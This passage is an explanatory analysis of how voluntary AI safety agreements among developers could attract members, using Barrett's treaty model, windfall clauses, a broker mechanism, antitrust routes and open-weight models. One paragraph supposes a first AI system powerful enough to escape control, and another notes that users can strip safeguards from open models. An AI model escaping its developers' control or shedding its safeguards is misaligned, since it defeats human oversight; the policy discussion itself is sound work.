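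The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backed it in September, Rubio-Licht reports. A legal requirement would stop a company from ending outside evaluation when the findings became inconvenient. But if the company could still choose its evaluators, it could legally replace a strict one with a lenient one.

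## How could an agreement cover firms that would rather stay outside?

A voluntary agreement can impose fines and inspections only on firms that sign it. Google and Meta declined to sign the Paris Call, so its terms do not bind them. In the ten-firm example, where a safety effort costs a firm 1 and gives every firm 0.3, each firm would rather leave the effort to the others. A few might still join if the agreement would collapse without them.

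### Four members and six outsiders

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many countries would join a treaty that no court could enforce. His model has three stages:

1. Each player decides whether to join.
2. The members decide together whether to make the effort, and choose whatever gives them the higher joint payoff.
3. Each outsider decides alone, and does best by not making it.

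Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, which lets him study the decision to join separately from cheating.

If *k* firms join and act, each gets 0.3*k* − 1, which is positive only if *k* is at least 4. If one of four members leaves, the other three would each lose 0.1 by continuing to act, so they stop, and the firm that left gets 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth firm has no such reason to join, because the four will act without it.

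| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 2.7 |

Only a group of four is stable. A member that left would lose 0.2, and an outsider that joined would fall from 1.2 to 0.5. The ten firms earn 8 in total, compared with 20 if all took part. Outsiders earn six times as much as members, so each firm wants to be one of the six. If the firms decide one after another, the first six stay out and the last four have to join, which gives a firm a reason to announce early that it won't sign.

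Barrett also found that agreements attract the fewest members when cooperation would achieve the most. His formula gives these results for ten firms if the benefit of each effort changes and the cost stays at 1:

| Benefit of each effort to every firm | Stable number of members | Total payoff if all ten act | Share of that total the stable group achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
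| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 50 | 20% |

When the benefit is large, even two firms gain by acting alone, so the rest can safely leave the work to them.

In Barrett's model, a threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. Harstad (2024) is less optimistic in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of research on climate agreements. A country joins once but decides every day whether to comply, and the other members keep their promises until they notice a breach. AI companies can hide a breach inside unreleased models, so their agreements probably need enforcement even among willing members.

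### Strict terms or many members

Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. In *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, Spycher and Winkler (2022) call this a choice between "narrow-but-deep" and "broad-but-shallow" agreements.

Weaker terms would not help in the ten-firm example, because halving the effort would halve both its cost and its benefit, and four firms would still join. Weaker terms help when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Suppose that *x* units of effort cost a firm *x*²/2 and that each unit gives every firm a benefit of 1. A firm acting alone then chooses 1 unit of effort. A strict agreement requires the effort that is best for its members jointly, and a weak one requires 35% of that.

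| Agreement | Members | Effort by each member | Total payoff for ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95 |
| Strict | 3 | 3 | 143 |
| Weak | 10 | 3.5 | 289 |
| Strict, if nobody could leave | 10 | 10 | 500 |

The weak agreement gains four times as much as the strict one because all ten firms find it just worthwhile to stay. This matches a result by the economists Michael Finus and Stefan Maus, which work by Harstad and by Spycher and Winkler builds on. But an agreement that required only 1 unit would also attract all ten firms and change nothing, and the White House Accord may be close to that.

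The advantage disappears in one version of Spycher and Winkler's model, where countries join first and then appoint representatives who care more about the damage than the countries themselves do. These representatives make up for the weak terms, and membership shrinks again. Shareholders seem unlikely to choose an AI company's leaders this way.

### What one outsider can undo

If nine of ten equally dirty factories stop polluting, they remove 90% of the pollution. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has compared AI commitments to campaigns against cages for hens, in which every company that changes its supplier helps some animals. A forum post, *I’m skeptical that corporate AI safety commitments work like @Holden Karnofsky suggests*, objects that a single AI company staying outside the agreement for a few months could undo most of the progress.

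How much an agreement can achieve while a firm stays outside depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose ten companies each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster, which makes the chance of at least one disaster 65%. If nine of them eliminate their risk, that chance falls to 10%, so the agreement achieves a great deal despite the outsider. But suppose the danger comes from the first system powerful enough to escape control. If the outsider is going to build that system anyway, restraint by the other nine only delays it.

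Delay can be valuable, and the post concedes that covering 60% of the industry at a critical time might reduce risk significantly. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts later danger to about 36% of its previous level. If the outsider is a year behind and its system would have carried a 30% risk, the delay could reduce this to 11%, but only if the outsider uses the research. Otherwise its system is as dangerous as before, and the delay helps only if others spend the year on defences, such as repairing software the system might attack.

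### Benefits that only members get

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash describe voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Members pay for cleaner production and in return get something that outsiders don't, such as a label that customers and regulators trust. The public gets the cleaner air, but the label gives a firm its own reason to join.

In the ten-firm example, a members-only benefit would bring in all ten firms if it were worth more than the 0.7 that each loses by acting. The club would have to withdraw the benefit from members that cheat, because otherwise they could collect it without acting.

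Safety information is a poor choice for a members-only benefit. A developer outside the agreement that doesn't know about a dangerous weakness may cause an accident that hurts members too. Commercial benefits avoid this problem. For example, a government could buy AI services only from members, or cloud companies could offer members better terms.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and *Earth stewardship* credits its success partly to that threat. It also describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate agreement with trade benefits for members only. But Barrett warns that large threats may not be credible, since carrying them out also hurts the countries that made them. He adds that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did. The trade threat therefore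 only had to bring in the remaining countries and stop production from moving there, which is easier than persuading the industrial countries.

### Pledges that wait for others

A firm may be willing to join only if enough others do. Negotiators can write this condition into an agreement, so that no firm has to act until a set number have signed.

Suppose the agreement takes effect only if all ten firms sign. Each firm then chooses between getting 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so all ten should sign. But if one firm refuses, the other nine are supposed to give up and get 0, when they could get 1.7 each by changing the rule and going ahead. A firm that expects them to do so will refuse and collect 2.7. The threat to give up is credible only if the minimum is four firms, because the three left after a refusal would do better to stop.

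Treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum they need to take effect. From this, Barrett infers that minimum-participation clauses mostly help countries coordinate and seldom stop free-riding. Such a clause is useful in a stag hunt, where each firm would rather slow down if the others do, because a conditional pledge lets a firm join without risking being the only one to slow down.

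The minimum should probably count computing power or capability rather than firms, since ten small signatories matter less than one leader. The example used earlier to find workable fines shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose membership is worth 0.80*c*, where *c* is the share of advanced AI capacity that is both inside the agreement and reliably checked. Complying costs 0.20, the fine is 1.46, and inspectors wrongly fine an honest member 6% of the time. Joining pays if:

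0.80*c* − 0.20 − 0.06 × 1.46 > 0, so *c* > 0.36

An honest firm loses 0.13 by joining at 20% coverage but gains 0.19 at 60%. The first members would lose money unless their pledges took effect only after coverage passed 36%, a threshold that depends entirely on invented inputs. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the next, which is the reverse of Barrett's pattern, where the fifth firm has less reason to join than the fourth. Coverage keeps growing if members mainly gain a trusted label or a common standard, but stalls if the main benefit is a safer world, which outsiders enjoy too.

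### Sharing the winner's gains

In a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it could also make developers more careful, because losing the race matters less when the winner has to share its profits.

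The clause reduces enmity, the measure of how much a firm minds a rival winning. If the winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize, and firms consider a donation *w* times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by:

(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τw*)

With *τ* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.4, enmity falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.625. A leader with a capability lead of 0.3 then chooses safety of 0.48 instead of 0.30, and the chance of disaster drops from 70% to 52%. In a two-firm race with a maximum capability of 1, the average chance of disaster across all possible leads falls from 67% to 49%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even after the donation, because the prize is worth more when disaster is less likely, and firms gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous.

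A windfall clause binds only if every competitor signs, so a firm could still refuse and expect the others to go ahead without it. Payment may also be hard to enforce, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges, because the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Companies would also have to agree on which causes the money would fund, because a firm that dislikes them has less reason to sign.

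### A broker that charges for cooperation

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, suggests making membership profitable from the start. An independent broker would help laboratories share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. It would charge for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. The charge is a Pigouvian tax, meaning that it equals the harm the deal causes to others by speeding up both laboratories.

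Suppose a deal is worth 20 in total to two laboratories. Arranging it themselves would cost them 12, while the broker charges 5, so each gets 4 without the broker and 7.5 with it. Once they have met, they could save 2.5 each by dealing directly, but the broker would then exclude them from later deals. If there is one such deal a year, a laboratory does better to stay with the broker if it values next year's profits at more than a quarter of this year's.

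The broker needs no power to punish firms beyond excluding them. But it begins by making AI development faster, in the hope that safety research will catch up. Kapelko proves that the "suicide region", where firms race even though they expect to lose by it, eventually disappears if the research improves safety and adds little to capability. That condition is hard to meet because much safety work also makes AI more useful, and a broker that failed to meet it would be funding the race. The fund must also eliminate the region before the leading laboratory deploys a dangerous system.

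### Fewer firms, or a cautious public one

Mergers would leave fewer firms to persuade. They might also help because, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, a crowded industry spends more of its resources on speed. But in Barrett's model, if the ten firms merged in pairs, two of the five new firms would join and the agreement would still cover 40% of the industry. If the ten became two, each would get back 1.5 for every 1 it spent on safety, so both would spend on safety without an agreement. The serious drawback is that customers would then have only two suppliers.

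A government could instead enter the race with its own developer, which never cuts safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives mixed results. If two private teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and full enmity, the stronger team can win with safety of at most 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the stronger team is public and always chooses complete safety, the weaker one can win with safety just below 0.8. The chance of disaster drops to about 20%, but the public team loses.

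Adding a third team that is private and has a capability of 0.6 reverses this result. The two private teams then compete as if the public one were absent, and the leader's advantage over its closest rival is only 0.1. The chance of disaster rises to 90%, compared with 80% if all three teams were private. A cautious public developer is therefore most useful when it has a single serious rival.

### Laws and contracts

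Barrett points out that companies can sign a contract that a court will enforce, if the law allows them to cooperate. Firms in one country therefore have an option that his countries lack. A contract can stop a member from cheating, but only a law can bind a firm that never signed. In the ten-firm example, a penalty above 0.7 on every firm that skipped the effort would bring in all ten.

In June 2026 Amodei said the government should have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the government, not a group of competitors, would impose the limit.

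### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price-fixing between competitors, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks a joint pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a classic violation. Joint testing carries less legal risk, though he suggests fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

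On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying customers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence they cite the leaders' public replies to Amodei and the July statement that employees signed. They accept that each company may slow down alone, or ask Congress for a law or an exemption.

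The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and public posts that committed nobody to a particular speed look like weak evidence of one. A pact with limits and inspections would be much easier to challenge, so the companies would face more antitrust risk once their commitments became meaningful.

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but the request met resistance. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Some senators were more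 sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They argued that guidance is easier to change as the technology develops and gives Congress less chance to write a bad rule. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

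The agencies are already rewriting their general advice on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had withdrawn the old version in December 2024. Companies have several possible routes to legal protection:

| Route | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Regulators explain which kinds of cooperation they accept | Customers can still sue |
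| Business review letter | The Justice Department comments on one proposal | Companies must submit their plan first, and customers can still sue |
| Broader law on joint research | Rule-of-reason treatment and no triple damages | The present law excludes limits on output |
| Exemption from Congress | No antitrust liability for the conduct it covers | Hard to write narrowly |
| Permission from a state | Protection from federal antitrust law | The state has to supervise the cooperation |

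Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue for having a state permit firms to cooperate on AI safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

The case for guidance is strong for shared tests and incident reports, which courts would probably accept anyway, but weaker for a joint pause. Private customers brought the September lawsuit, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped them. Companies that want to jointly limit how fast they develop AI probably need a law, either to protect their agreement or to replace it.

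### Protection for the companies already ahead

An exemption would also let the largest companies agree on standards that smaller ones can't meet. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a "long history" of industries doing this in the name of safety. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

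Compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. A $10 million annual audit would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Any members-only benefit large enough to bring in a reluctant firm also puts firms that can't afford to join at a serious disadvantage.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue. These exemptions address the complaint about audit costs well, but they leave outsiders free to build dangerous systems until their revenue passes the threshold. If the exemption depended on what a model can do, most small companies would still be protected, but the rules would cover any that built a dangerous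 model.

A rule can reduce a real danger and still protect the companies that write it from competition. The objection that it protects them is a reason to have somebody other than the leading companies set the terms, and to admit any firm that meets them. This objection applies more strongly to a freeze than to a limit that lets rivals catch up.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

American law can reach a foreign developer that wants American customers, chips or cloud services. It has little power over one that trains and sells its models at home, so a wider agreement would have to involve governments. In Barrett's model, two players can always sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future and can see what the other does. If the United States and China control nearly all advanced AI, the obstacles are therefore verification and uncertainty about how long other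 countries will stay behind, rather than the number of countries.

An agreement has to cover the decision to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them afterward. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Penalizing the developer later would not make the downloaded copies safer, and the agreement can't expel anonymous users who were never members.

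High coverage can also be misleading when developers publish their models. An agreement might include 95% of the world's advanced computing power, but a developer with the other 5% could publish one capable model for thousands of people to use. The time that members gain by slowing down then depends on how far the best open model is behind them. Yet open models also give customers an alternative to the leading companies, so a ban on publishing them would especially benefit those companies. A rule that applied only above a tested level of danger would not affect most open models, but regulators would have to run the test before release, because afterwards it would be too late.
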